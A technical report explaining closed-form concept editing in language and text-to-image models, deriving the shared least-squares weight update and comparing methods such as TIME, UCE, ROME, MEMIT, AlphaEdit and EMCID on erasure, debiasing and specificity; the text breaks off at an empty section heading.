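# Concept editing in language models without fine-tuning

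## What a concept edit is, and how the two kinds of model are built

Concept editing changes what a trained AI model does with one idea, such as a person, an object, an artistic style or a whole subject, and leaves the rest of the model as it was. For example, a text-to-image model, which draws a picture from a written prompt, normally imitates Van Gogh when asked for a painting in his style. After an edit of the kind that Kim and Qi (2025) describe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the same prompt produces a generic painting. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, made a comparable edit to Gemma-2-2B-it, a small open language model from Google. The edit took away its ability to answer questions about golf. Before the edit, the model correctly named the green as the part of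 a golf course that contains the cup. Afterwards, it answered the same question with a sentence about pool tables and pockets.

People want such edits because artists object to models that copy their styles, and data-protection law obliges companies to act on deletion requests. The obvious alternative is to clean up the training data and retrain the model, which is expensive. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, add that the effects are hard to predict, since removing one kind of unwanted content from the data can expose another. With a language model, it may also be unclear what to remove. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, observe that knowledge of a person or an event usually comes from many documents, and that the original corpus is often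 no longer available.

### Concepts and facts

Most editing methods for language models were designed for single facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (the Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). Editing the fact means replacing the object, so that the model completes the sentence with "Paris". The edit doesn't change the reverse statement, that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle, which requires a second edit.

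A concept spans many facts and many contexts. Yamashita and colleagues define it as an entity together with every triple in which it appears, whether as subject or as object. The concept of Harry Potter therefore includes his defeat of Voldemort, his studies at Hogwarts and every other such fact that the model can reproduce. An edit that removes the concept must stop the model both from answering "Harry Potter" when asked who defeated Voldemort and from answering "Hogwarts" when asked where Harry Potter studied.

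Triples do not cover everything. Yamashita and colleagues set aside procedural knowledge, such as how to make a bomb, and Van Gogh's brushwork is not really a list of relations either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues doubt that the list could be complete in practice, because removing uranium fact by fact would mean listing every relation involving uranium that the model has learned. They prefer a looser definition, in which a concept is a group of features, examples or words that people can understand, that share a property, and that researchers can localise in the model's internal representations. The last condition assumes that a concept has a findable place inside the model, which experiments have to establish case by case.

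A concept edit can have one of four aims. One is to *replace* the concept, so that the model treats it as another. Gandikota and colleagues, for example, make an image model treat the name of the artist Kelly McKernan like the word "art". Another aim is to *erase* the concept. In image models the two aims overlap, because the model draws something for any prompt, so the editor has to choose what it draws instead of the erased concept. For "nudity", Gandikota and colleagues choose whatever the model would draw from an empty prompt. In language models, erasure can be defined without naming a substitute. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, ask that the edited model do no better than chance on a set of questions about the concept and as well as before on everything else.

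An editor can also *add* to a concept. An image model usually draws red roses when the prompt doesn't give a colour, and an earlier method called TIME changes the model so that it draws blue ones for "a pack of roses". Gandikota and colleagues counter bias by adding attributes of gender or race to "doctor" in chosen proportions, so that the model stops drawing nearly the same doctor every time.

Finally, an editor can *redefine* a concept, keeping its name but changing what the name means. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) built a test of such edits from 452 concepts in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*. For example, they replace the definition of "publisher" with that of another concept, then check whether the model still classes Victoria University Press as a publisher. If the model gives the new definition but still classes the press as a publisher, the edit has changed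 little beyond the definition the model can recite.

### Inside a language model

The language models discussed here are *autoregressive transformers*. Such a model takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. To write an answer, the surrounding program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each token in an answer about golf therefore becomes part of the input for all the tokens after it. If an edit fails to suppress one golf word, that word can make other golf words more likely.

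Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens within a single run. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in a table called the *embedding matrix*. It then passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, 96 of them in the case of GPT-3. Each block contains an *attention layer* followed by an *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron, a small two-layer network). Neither layer overwrites the vector that comes in. Each computes something from it and adds the result:

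$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after block $l$, and $a$ and $m$ are the contributions of the attention and MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the *residual stream*. What one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless some layer adds its negative. This is convenient for editing because a change at one point can affect all later computation. Because the stream is a sum, information about a concept can also enter it at many points, including the embedding matrix.

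Attention layers move information between positions. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position. That vector began as the embedding of "downtown", so attention has to add information from the earlier words. Each position produces a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The better one position's query matches a second position's key, the more of the second position's value the layer copies to the first. In these models, the layers copy only from earlier tokens to later ones.

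MLP layers work on each position separately. Gur-Arieh and colleagues write the output of one as a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The index $i$ now runs over the hidden units of the layer. Each unit adds a fixed vector $v_i$, its *MLP vector*, to the residual stream, scaled by a strength $a_i$ that depends on the incoming vector $x$. One can thus read the layer as a store in which certain patterns trigger a unit and the unit then supplies its content. Much of the work on editing language models starts from this reading and so targets the MLP layers first.

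After the last block, an *unembedding matrix* turns the final position's vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model converts the scores into probabilities, and the process repeats for the next token.

### Inside a text-to-image diffusion model

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. Kim and Qi use Stable Diffusion, an openly available model, as their standard example and divide it into three components. A *text encoder* turns the prompt into a series of vectors. A denoising network starts from random noise and, at each of many steps, predicts the noise in the current image and subtracts some of it. The network works on a compressed version of the image to save computation, and a decoder expands the result into a full picture.

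At each step the network makes its prediction twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty one. The sampling procedure then exaggerates the difference between the two:

$$\tilde{\Phi}(z_t, c) = \Phi(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(z_t, c) - \Phi(z_t, \varnothing)\big)$$

In this formula, $z_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, $c$ is the encoded prompt, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, and $\alpha$ is a number above 1 that sets how strongly the prompt affects the image. The model already uses the empty prompt, so it is a natural replacement for a concept that an editor wants to tone down.

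The words reach the picture through *cross-attention* layers inside the denoising network. These work like the attention layers of a language model with one difference: the queries come from positions in the image, and the keys and values come from the text. Gandikota and colleagues write the text side as two matrix multiplications, applied to each text vector $c_i$:

$$k_i = W_k c_i, \qquad v_i = W_v c_i$$

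The match between an image position's query and the key $k_i$ determines how much that part of the picture draws on the word, and the value $v_i$ determines what the word contributes there. When a prompt names Van Gogh, his name therefore affects the image only through the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$, which act on text alone.

The language models described above have no such pathway. The prompt, any information the model adds about the concept, and the partial answer all share one residual stream, and every attention layer computes its queries, keys and values from that stream.

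Not all image models have this design. Some are autoregressive and build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), many erasure methods assume a diffusion model and do not transfer to autoregressive ones, but direct edits of cross-attention weights can apply to both.

In the editing literature, "key" and "value" have a second meaning besides their use in attention. The key is the input vector that stands for the concept, and the value is the output vector that the edited matrix should return for it. Meng and colleagues note in a footnote that their keys and values have no connection with those of attention. The two meanings can be confused in cross-attention, because the matrix that an editor changes may be the one that produces attention keys.

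### What "without fine-tuning" covers

Fine-tuning a model means training it further. An algorithm measures how far the model's outputs on a set of examples are from the desired ones, then calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the error (the *gradient*). It moves the weights slightly and repeats the process. An edit counts as being made without fine-tuning if the model's own weights do not go through this process. Such edits can still require quite different amounts of computation, so it is more useful to place them on a scale of computation than to ask only whether they avoid fine-tuning.

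The lightest edits leave the weights unchanged. While the model runs, a program changes its *activations*, the vectors that pass through it, for instance by subtracting a certain direction from the residual stream at every step. Researchers call this *steering*. It lasts only as long as someone applies it, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues consider a serious weakness, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the intervention.

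*Closed-form edits* change the weights themselves by solving an equation once for the new matrix. One example is Unified Concept Editing (UCE), by Gandikota and colleagues, which takes less than a minute.

Some methods use gradient descent, but not on the model's weights. In Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), Meng and colleagues use it to find a single vector that makes the model predict the new object when substituted for the output of a chosen MLP layer at the subject's last token. They state that this search does not itself alter the weights. They then compute, in closed form, a weight change that causes the layer to produce that vector.

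The most demanding edits depend on a *sparse autoencoder*, a separately trained network that rewrites a model's vectors as sums of a few features, many of which people can name. PISCES, the method behind the golf example, needs one. The PISCES paper treats the autoencoder's training as preparation done once for all concepts, but concedes that it adds significantly to the resources the method needs. EMBER, the method of Suslik and colleagues, is similarly demanding because it breaks token embeddings into features with a matrix factorisation that has to be fitted by repeated least squares for each concept.

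Ordinary training falls outside the range of edits considered here, and so do *low-rank adapters*, small extra matrices that developers train by gradient descent while the original weights stay frozen. Adapters take little compute to train, but they are still trained on examples. Yamashita and colleagues also remove concepts by gradient updates to the model. This report uses such methods as the standard of comparison.

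Authors disagree about which methods count as "training-free". *ActErase* (Sun et al., 2026) applies the term to UCE. *EGLOCE* (2026) classes closed-form weight updates as training-based and reserves "training-free" for methods that leave the model unchanged, while Kim and Qi put closed-form edits in a separate category. The label in a paper's title is therefore a poor guide. Someone editing a model needs to know which numbers a method fits, on what data, and whether it must fit them again for each concept.

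### How to tell whether an edit has worked

An edit that made a model produce only gibberish would also stop it from answering questions about golf, so researchers score edits on several measures together and often check separately that the edited model still writes coherent text.

*Efficacy* is how well the edit works on the prompts it targets. After an effective edit to erase golf, the model no longer names the green when asked where the cup is. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ask the edited model 50 open questions per concept, have a second language model grade the answers, and compare the score with the one from before the edit. The target score depends on the test format. Suslik and colleagues point out that on a multiple-choice test with four options, a model with the concept completely erased would score 25%, the same as guessing. For image models, Gandikota and colleagues generate 500 pictures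 for an erased object, such as a French horn, and use an image classifier to check whether the object appears.

*Generality* is whether the edit holds under other wordings and in other contexts. Meng and colleagues edited a model to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, then gave it sentences to complete that did not mention his field, such as one about his frequent collaborators. A general edit should make the model treat him as a physician there too. The test is harder for concepts, because a model can lose the ability to produce an answer but still recognise it. Suslik and colleagues therefore write every question in two versions, one open-ended and one with four options.

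*Specificity* is whether the model's other knowledge survives the edit. After the edit to Pierre Curie, the model should still give the same field for Robert Millikan, another physicist. After the removal of Harry Potter, it should still answer questions about *The Lord of the Rings*. Many researchers also run MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, but a good score is weak evidence of a clean edit. As Meng and colleagues explain, the damage is most likely to affect close neighbours of the edited subject, which a random sample of unrelated facts will mostly miss. Wang and colleagues call specificity *locality* and efficacy *reliability*.

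*Relearning* is the return of an erased concept after brief training on related text that does not contain the tested answers. Suppose an edited model can no longer give the first name of Draco Malfoy's father. A tester takes passages about Harry Potter, removes every sentence that might reveal an answer, fine-tunes the model on the rest, and asks again. If the model now outputs "Lucius", it cannot have got the name from those passages. The name was still recoverable from the weights, and the edit had only stopped the model from retrieving it. This inference depends on the filtering. Gur-Arieh and colleagues first drop sentences that closely resemble any of the answers, then drop sentences from which a separate question-answering model can extract one.

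## The least-squares weight edit shared by both fields

Among closed-form editors, TIME and UCE change the cross-attention matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ of an image model, while ROME and its successors change the second matrix of an MLP layer in a language model. The columns of this MLP matrix are the MLP vectors, and its input is the list of strengths $a_i$. In both cases, the goal is to make a matrix $W_0$ return a new value for the concept's key while changing its outputs for all other inputs as little as possible.

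Meng and colleagues take the idea from the *linear associative memories* that Kohonen and Anderson described in 1972, before either kind of model existed. Any matrix can act as a store of key-value pairs, where multiplying the matrix by a key returns something close to the matching value. When many keys overlap, no matrix can return every value exactly, so one chooses the matrix with the smallest total squared error. Changing a stored pair is then a least-squares problem with an exact solution, like fitting a straight line to a cloud of points.

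### Deriving the solution

Let $c_i$ be the keys to edit and $v_i^*$ their new values. Let $c'_j$ be the keys to protect, whose outputs should stay at $W_0c'_j$. The editor looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$L(W)=\sum_i \lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_j \lVert Wc'_j-W_0c'_j\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W_0\rVert_F^2$$

The first sum measures how far the outputs for the edited keys are from their new values, and the second measures how far the outputs for the protected keys move from their old values. The last term is the sum of the squared changes to the matrix entries, multiplied by $\lambda$, a positive number that the editor chooses. It limits how much the edit affects inputs that are neither edited nor protected.

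At the lowest point of $L$, its derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$2\sum_i (Wc_i-v_i^*)c_i^\top+2\sum_j (W-W_0)c'_jc_j'^\top+2\lambda(W-W_0)=0$$

Moving every term with $W$ to the left gives

$$W\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^\top+\sum_j c'_jc_j'^\top+\lambda I\Big)=\sum_i v_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_j W_0c'_jc_j'^\top+\lambda W_0$$

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the new matrix:

$$W=\Big(\sum_i v_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_j W_0c'_jc_j'^\top+\lambda W_0\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^\top+\sum_j c'_jc_j'^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

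The inverse always exists, and the solution is therefore unique, because the products $cc^\top$ can never cancel the positive contribution of $\lambda I$. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) prove this for TIME in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Without $\lambda I$, the bracketed matrix would have an inverse only if there were as many linearly independent keys as components in a key.

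It helps to look at the change $\Delta=W-W_0$ by itself. Put the edited keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and the missing differences $v_i^*-W_0c_i$ as the columns of a matrix $R$. Collect everything protective in $M=\sum_j c'_jc_j'^\top+\lambda I$. Then

$$\Delta=RK^\top\big(KK^\top+M\big)^{-1}$$

For a single edited key $c$ with missing difference $r$, the change in the output for any input $x$ simplifies to

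$$\Delta x=\frac{c^\top M^{-1}x}{1+c^\top M^{-1}c}\;r$$

Because the fraction is a single number, the edit shifts the output for every input along the same line $r$. The size of the shift depends on how much the input overlaps with the edited key after $M^{-1}$ reweights the directions. Side effects are therefore weaker, stronger or reversed versions of the intended change. Published editors differ mostly in their choice of $M$.

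### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that $W_0$ is the identity matrix, so that every output initially equals its input. The editor wants the key $c=(1,0)$ to return $v^*=(0,1)$, sets $\lambda=0.1$ and protects nothing. The formula gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.09&0\\0.91&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix sends $c$ to about $(0.09, 0.91)$. It falls short of the target by one part in eleven because closing the remaining gap would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error. A related concept has the key $(0.8, 0.6)$, which points in a similar direction to $c$. If $c$ stood for one painter, this could be another with a similar style. The edit should leave this key unchanged, but moves it to about $(0.07, 1.33)$. The key $(0,1)$ does not move because it is perpendicular to $c$.

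Now the editor protects the related key. That key's output improves to about $(0.66, 0.74)$, fairly close to where it began, but the edit becomes weaker, with $c$ now going to about $(0.19, 0.81)$. Protection also shifts most of the damage to $(0,1)$, an unlisted key that was safe before and now moves to about $(0.84, 0.16)$.

This is unavoidable in two dimensions, because the outputs for two independent keys determine every entry of a two-by-two matrix. Since $(0,1) = \big((0.8,0.6) - 0.8\,(1,0)\big)/0.6$, the output for $(0,1)$ must be the same combination of the outputs for the other two keys. A perfect edit with perfect protection would therefore send $(0,1)$ to about $(1.33, -0.33)$.

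A third dimension could remove the conflict. Suppose each key had one more component, equal to $0.6$ for the edited concept and zero for the other two. An update that used only this component could move the edited concept to any output and leave the others unchanged. In general, perfect protection is possible if the edited key is not a weighted sum of the protected ones, because part of it is then perpendicular to all of them. If that part is small, the update must be large to have its full effect, and a large update disturbs more of the inputs that are not on the list. In the two-dimensional example, the part of $c$ perpendicular to the protected direction has length $0.6$. If it had length $0.2$, a perfect edit would need an update three times as large.

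Real keys have hundreds or thousands of components, which makes such a part likely, because two random directions in a thousand dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about $0.03$. But keys in a trained model are not random, and those for related concepts lie close together. Each independent protected key also uses up one more direction.

Spare directions also allow many different matrices to satisfy the same requests. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, point out that in large cross-attention layers, the edit and the protected list do not determine a single matrix. The penalty $\lambda$ selects the solution with the smallest squared change, which spreads tiny adjustments across the whole matrix. They consider this a poor choice for large image models and add a penalty that pushes most entries to zero. Their objective has no one-step solution, so by default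 they run 1,000 rounds of closed-form updates.

### The published editors as cases

TIME is the case without protected keys. Its matrix $M$ is just $\lambda I$, and Orgad and colleagues give the solution as

$$W=\Big(\lambda W_0+\sum_i v_i^*c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i c_ic_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

Each token of a prompt such as "a pack of roses" supplies one key, and a second prompt containing "blue" supplies the values. The penalty treats all directions alike, whether many concepts use them or none do. The choice of $\lambda$ balances generality against specificity. In a trial on eight validation edits, raising it from $0.1$ to $100{,}000$ cut generality from 67.8% to 33.1% and raised specificity from 65.4% to 74.5%, but varying it between $0.1$ and $10$ made little difference. This may be because, for a single key $c$, the edit misses a fraction $\lambda/(\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda)$ of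 the intended change, which is negligible until $\lambda$ approaches the squared length of the key.

Gandikota and colleagues built UCE by restoring the second sum, which lets the editor name concepts to protect. Their main formula has no $\lambda$, but it also requires an invertible matrix, so they add an artificial protected key along each coordinate axis. The outer products of these keys with themselves sum to the identity matrix, so TIME's general penalty is equivalent to protecting every axis as if it were a concept. Novello and Tonello write UCE with separate weights for the two kinds of protection, which gives the general formula above when the weight on named concepts is 1.

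When each new value is the old output for some other text vector $c_i^*$, as it is when UCE erases a style, $W_0$ factors out of the solution:

$$W=W_0\Big(\sum_i c_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_j c'_jc_j'^\top+\lambda I\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^\top+\sum_j c'_jc_j'^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

Everything to the right of $W_0$ depends only on the text vectors, so if all the cross-attention layers receive the same text vectors, the edit is equivalent to correcting those vectors once before they reach any layer. An editor can also solve for each matrix separately and change only some of them. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, apply a closed-form update only to the few layers that control the attribute being edited.

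ROME handles one key and allows no error on it. Meng and colleagues require $Wc=v^*$ exactly and, among all matrices that satisfy this, choose the one that disturbs the stored pairs least. In the notation used here, their solution is

$$\Delta=\frac{r\,(C^{-1}c)^\top}{c^\top C^{-1}c}$$

The matrix $C$ sums the products $kk^\top$ over the keys the layer already stores. Nobody has a list of these keys, so researchers estimate $C$ from the inputs the layer receives when the model processes a sample of Wikipedia. Up to a constant factor, the estimate is the *uncentred covariance* of typical keys. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the components of $c$ that typical keys share and enlarges the rare ones, so the update depends mainly on what is distinctive about the subject.

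If $C$ replaces $M$, ROME's formula is the single-key formula from the derivation without the 1 in the denominator. The two updates then point in the same direction and differ only in size. In the second version of the two-dimensional example, where the related key is protected, ROME's rule with $C$ equal to $M$ would send $c$ exactly to $(0,1)$, the related key to about $(0.63, 0.77)$ and the unlisted key to about $(1.04, -0.04)$. The outputs for the related and unlisted keys would change slightly more than under the single-key formula.

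An exact constraint on a single key does not cover thousands of edits at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore returned to a sum of squared errors for their method MEMIT:

$$\Delta=RK^\top\big(KK^\top+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]\big)^{-1}$$

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as versions of one objective, preserving old associations while memorising new ones. ROME requires the edited weights to fit the new association exactly. MEMIT instead minimises the error in fitting new associations, which permits a closed-form solution for a whole batch.

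In MEMIT, unlike in TIME, $\lambda$ multiplies the average of $kk^\top$ over typical keys. A usual value is 15,000, which has the same effect as putting 15,000 typical keys on the protected list, each with the same weight as one new fact. This protects average inputs rather than particular neighbours, so if the edited concept is golf, the key for a closely related game has no more weight than any other. With UCE, the editor can choose which neighbours to protect.

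In deriving MEMIT, Meng and colleagues assume that pre-training made $W_0$ the best least-squares fit to its existing pairs. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes the same assumption for models that write text by filling in masked tokens. The formula does not depend on this assumption, because the same update follows if the protected values are whatever $W_0$ returns now, as they are in UCE. The assumption is needed only to claim that those outputs are the model's memories.

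MEMIT also spreads each change over several MLP layers, six of them in GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. It edits the layers in order and makes a sixth of the required change in the first layer, a fifth of what remains in the second, and so on until the last layer, which gets all that is left. It recomputes the keys after each step because each edit changes the inputs to later layers. MEMIT is still a standard reference point, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent methods that first locate a fact and then edit it.

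Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AlphaEdit* that MEMIT and similar methods trade old knowledge against new and give the new too much weight, so damage builds up over a series of edits. Unlike ROME, which makes the edit exact, AlphaEdit aims to make the protection of old knowledge exact by confining the update to the *null space* of the protected keys, the set of directions in which none of them has any component.

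To find these directions, Fang and colleagues follow earlier practice and collect keys from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. They then decompose $K_0K_0^\top$ into perpendicular directions (*eigenvectors*), each with a number (its *eigenvalue*) that measures how strongly the protected keys use it. They keep the directions with eigenvalue zero as the columns of $\hat U$ and form the projection $P=\hat U\hat U^\top$. Multiplying a vector by $P$ removes everything except its components in the unused directions. Since $PK_0=0$, an update that ends in $P$ has no effect on any protected key. The best such update is

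$$\Delta=RK^\top P\big(K_pK_p^\top P+KK^\top P+I\big)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, which also need protection. The matrix $P$ does not depend on the edit, so one computation serves for all later ones. Without earlier edits, this is what the general solution approaches as the weight on the protected keys grows without limit, with $\lambda$ fixed at 1. In the two-dimensional example, with $\lambda$ kept at $0.1$, the projection holds the related key at exactly $(0.8, 0.6)$. The edited key goes to about $(0.22, 0.78)$, and the unlisted one again to about $(1.04, -0.04)$. Image editing has its own version of the technique in SPEED, which Novello and Tonello list among the closed-form erasers.

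In practice, the guarantee is only approximate. With 100,000 protected keys in far fewer dimensions, there may be no direction orthogonal to all of them. Fang and colleagues note in a footnote that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so they keep every direction whose eigenvalue is at most $0.01$. The protected outputs can therefore change, but their total squared change is at most a hundredth of the squared size of the update, which is small unless the update is large.

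### What the algebra assumes

Every step above relies on the edited part of the model being a linear map. The matrix itself is exactly linear in both kinds of model, but the computation that follows it is not. In cross-attention, the keys pass through a softmax, which turns match scores into proportions. In a language model, later layers process the edited layer's output nonlinearly. The least-squares solution minimises the error in the output of one matrix, and a small error there can still visibly change the picture or the answer. MEMIT has to recompute its keys after each layer for the same reason.

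The algebra also assumes that the same key vector, or nearly the same one, appears whenever the concept does and at no other time. In a language model, the vector at a name varies with the words before it, so ROME averages it over a set of random prefixes.

Editing a concept one fact at a time creates a further difficulty. According to *MEMIT-Merge* (2025), MEMIT derives its key from the subject and the text before it, so two facts about one subject can have the same key and different values. Editing both where Harry Potter studied and whom he defeated would then require one matrix to return two outputs for the same input. The least-squares solution is the average of the two values, which may express neither fact. This conflict will come up constantly in fact-by-fact editing, and the solution is to use a single value that carries all the changes together.

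The opposite failure occurs when inputs unrelated to the concept resemble its key. The edited matrix processes every token of every prompt, and the edit affects each token according to its overlap with the key. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, made edits with AlphaEdit and then tested prompts about other facts. Some prompts reused the edit's sentence with a different name, and others asked the same thing in quite different words. The most likely next token changed for 56.6% of the similarly worded prompts and 49.3% of the others, so shared wording added only modestly to the disturbance found in both groups. The new token was rarely an edited answer, since edited answers appeared among the twenty most likely tokens for only about 2% of prompts in either group.

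Finally, the formula takes $v^*$ as given, so it installs a bad value as accurately as a good one. Image-editing methods can take the value from another prompt, for example by using the value for "art" in place of the one for a painter's name. Language models have no ready-made vector for an answer that leaves out one concept, so methods for them have to search for one.

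## Editing the cross-attention weights of text-to-image models

To make Stable Diffusion treat "Van Gogh" as if it meant "a painting", an editor first runs both phrases through the text encoder. Gandikota and colleagues use the vector at the last token of each phrase, so the key $c$ comes from "Van Gogh" and its replacement $c^*$ comes from "a painting". Multiplying $c^*$ by the old $W_k$ and $W_v$ of each cross-attention layer gives the outputs that the edited matrices should return for "Van Gogh". The editor then lists any artists to protect, solves the least-squares equation for each matrix, and replaces the old matrices with the new ones.

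Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, with two matrices to solve for in each. All 32 matrices take the same text vectors as input, so one matrix inversion is enough for all of them. This helps explain why the new weights take less than a minute to compute. The editor doesn't need any images to compute them.

These matrices are convenient to edit. In early Stable Diffusion models, the prompt affects the picture only through them. The text encoder runs once per picture, so they also receive the same text vectors at every denoising step. A matrix that gives the right output for "Van Gogh" at the first step therefore gives it at every later step.

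The key varies somewhat between prompts because the text encoder has its own attention layers. The vector at the end of "Van Gogh" depends on the words before the name, and the words after it pick up some information about the painter. An edit computed from the name alone must also work on these slightly different vectors, and in Stable Diffusion it usually does. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's attention, which lets each word draw only on earlier words, so the last token of a name holds the crucial information about it.

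### Results on early Stable Diffusion

TIME changes what a model assumes when a prompt leaves something unspecified. It has no list of concepts to protect, so an edit that makes doctors female can also make teachers female. Gandikota and colleagues measured the effect of this interference by comparing TIME with their own method, UCE, on 35 professions. Their score is 0 when half the pictures of a profession show women and 1 when all of them show the same gender. Stable Diffusion averaged 0.67, or a split of about 84 to 16. TIME lowered the score to 0.44, TIME with a protected list to 0.31, and UCE to 0.22, or about 61 to 39.

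UCE outperforms TIME partly because it solves the equation more than once. Stable Diffusion drew women for the prompt "CEO" only 6% of the time. To correct this, UCE adds the text vectors for "male" and "female" to the target in some proportion, solves for the weights, generates test pictures, and uses a classifier to count the genders. If the ratio is still off, it adjusts the proportion and solves again. Once a profession is within five percentage points of the goal, UCE adds it to the protected list so that later corrections to other professions don't undo the change. The figure of under a minute covers only computing the weights from given targets, and generating the test pictures takes extra time.

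Correcting a bias in one attribute can introduce a bias in another. In samples of 100 pictures, 48% of those for "a black person" showed men, compared with 96% for "a native american person". Editing a model to add racial variety to a profession may therefore shift the profession's gender balance. The word "successful" had a similar effect, raising the share of men from half for "a person" to 88% for "successful person".

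Erasing objects was easier. Gandikota and colleagues made a separate edit for each of ten object classes and checked the results with an image classifier. On average, the classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%. Golf balls fell from 97.4% to 0.8%, while garbage trucks were the most persistent, at 14.8%. The classifier's accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at about 80%, even without a protected list. With ESD-u, an erasure method that uses fine-tuning, the classifier still recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, and its accuracy on the other classes fell to 63.2%. The comparison clearly favours UCE, but it is a mild test of specificity because the ten classes, which include churches, parachutes and French horns, have little in common.

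Gandikota and colleagues tested how many edits the cross-attention matrices can take by erasing the styles of growing numbers of artists from a list of 1,000 and protecting the rest. They measured general picture quality with FID, the statistical distance between generated and real pictures, for which lower is better. FID was 15.1 with 100 artists erased, close to the original model's 14.5, but it rose to 72.4 with 500 erased, and the pictures no longer matched their prompts well. After 50 erasures, the same prompt and random seed already gave a noticeably different picture, though still a suitable one.

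One UCE edit can also combine several aims. A single model with erased styles, debiased professions and moderated nudity scored 0.27 for gender balance, a little worse than the 0.22 of a model edited for that alone. On a standard set of risky prompts, it produced 58% fewer pictures classified as nude, compared with 49% fewer for an edit targeting only nudity and 64% fewer for ESD-u. Many such pictures still remained, so nudity proved much harder to remove than golf balls.

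### Editing the text encoder instead

*Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) edits the text encoder because UCE collapses when the number of artists reaches somewhere between 100 and 500. Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder is a small transformer with 12 blocks, so methods designed for language models apply to it almost unchanged. An earlier editor, ReFACT, used ROME's approach there by changing the MLP in a single layer. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, ReFACT no longer made the requested changes reliably after 30 edits, though it left the model's other abilities intact.

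EMCID, the method of Xiong and colleagues, follows MEMIT and spreads its changes over all the encoder's MLP layers except the last. It estimates typical keys from a large set of picture captions, whereas MEMIT uses Wikipedia. Like ROME, it searches for the new values. To turn "US president" into "Joe Biden", EMCID uses 200 steps of gradient descent to find a vector to add at the last token of "US president". It optimizes this vector to make the encoder's summary of the prompt match its summary for "Joe Biden", and to make the denoising network predict the same noise for both.

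This makes EMCID slower than UCE for a single concept. The search takes up to 92 seconds per concept on one consumer graphics card, and the closed-form step then takes 10 seconds or less for 300 concepts. At that rate, a thousand concepts would need about 25 hours on one card, though the independent searches can run in parallel. But EMCID can make many more edits without ruining the model. Xiong and colleagues used it to erase up to 1,000 artists' styles with little effect on other pictures, while UCE had ruined the model by 500.

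Xiong and colleagues also tested whether editing could improve the model. Stable Diffusion draws some things correctly only when the prompt uses their more common names. For example, it can draw a "junco" but not a "snowbird", which is the same bird. They collected 140 such less common names and redirected each to its better-known equivalent. A classifier then rated the pictures for the intended class from 0 to 1. EMCID raised the average rating by 0.57 on simple prompts and by 0.35 on more varied ones, while ratings for unedited classes fell by 0.14. UCE made no improvement and reduced the ratings for unedited classes by 0.75, even with 200 classes on its protected list. FID rose from 13.9 to 15.0 with EMCID and to 138 with UCE.

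Xiong and colleagues attribute UCE's failure to its objective, which covers only the text and not what the denoising network does with it. One of their experiments casts doubt on this. On a different task with 100 edits, they ran EMCID with the text goal alone. The edits worked almost as well as with both goals (0.51 against 0.53), and the damage to other concepts was nearly the same (0.143 against 0.140). EMCID's advantage over UCE therefore probably comes more from where it edits and from its broad estimate of typical keys than from taking the image into account.

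### Where the knowledge sits

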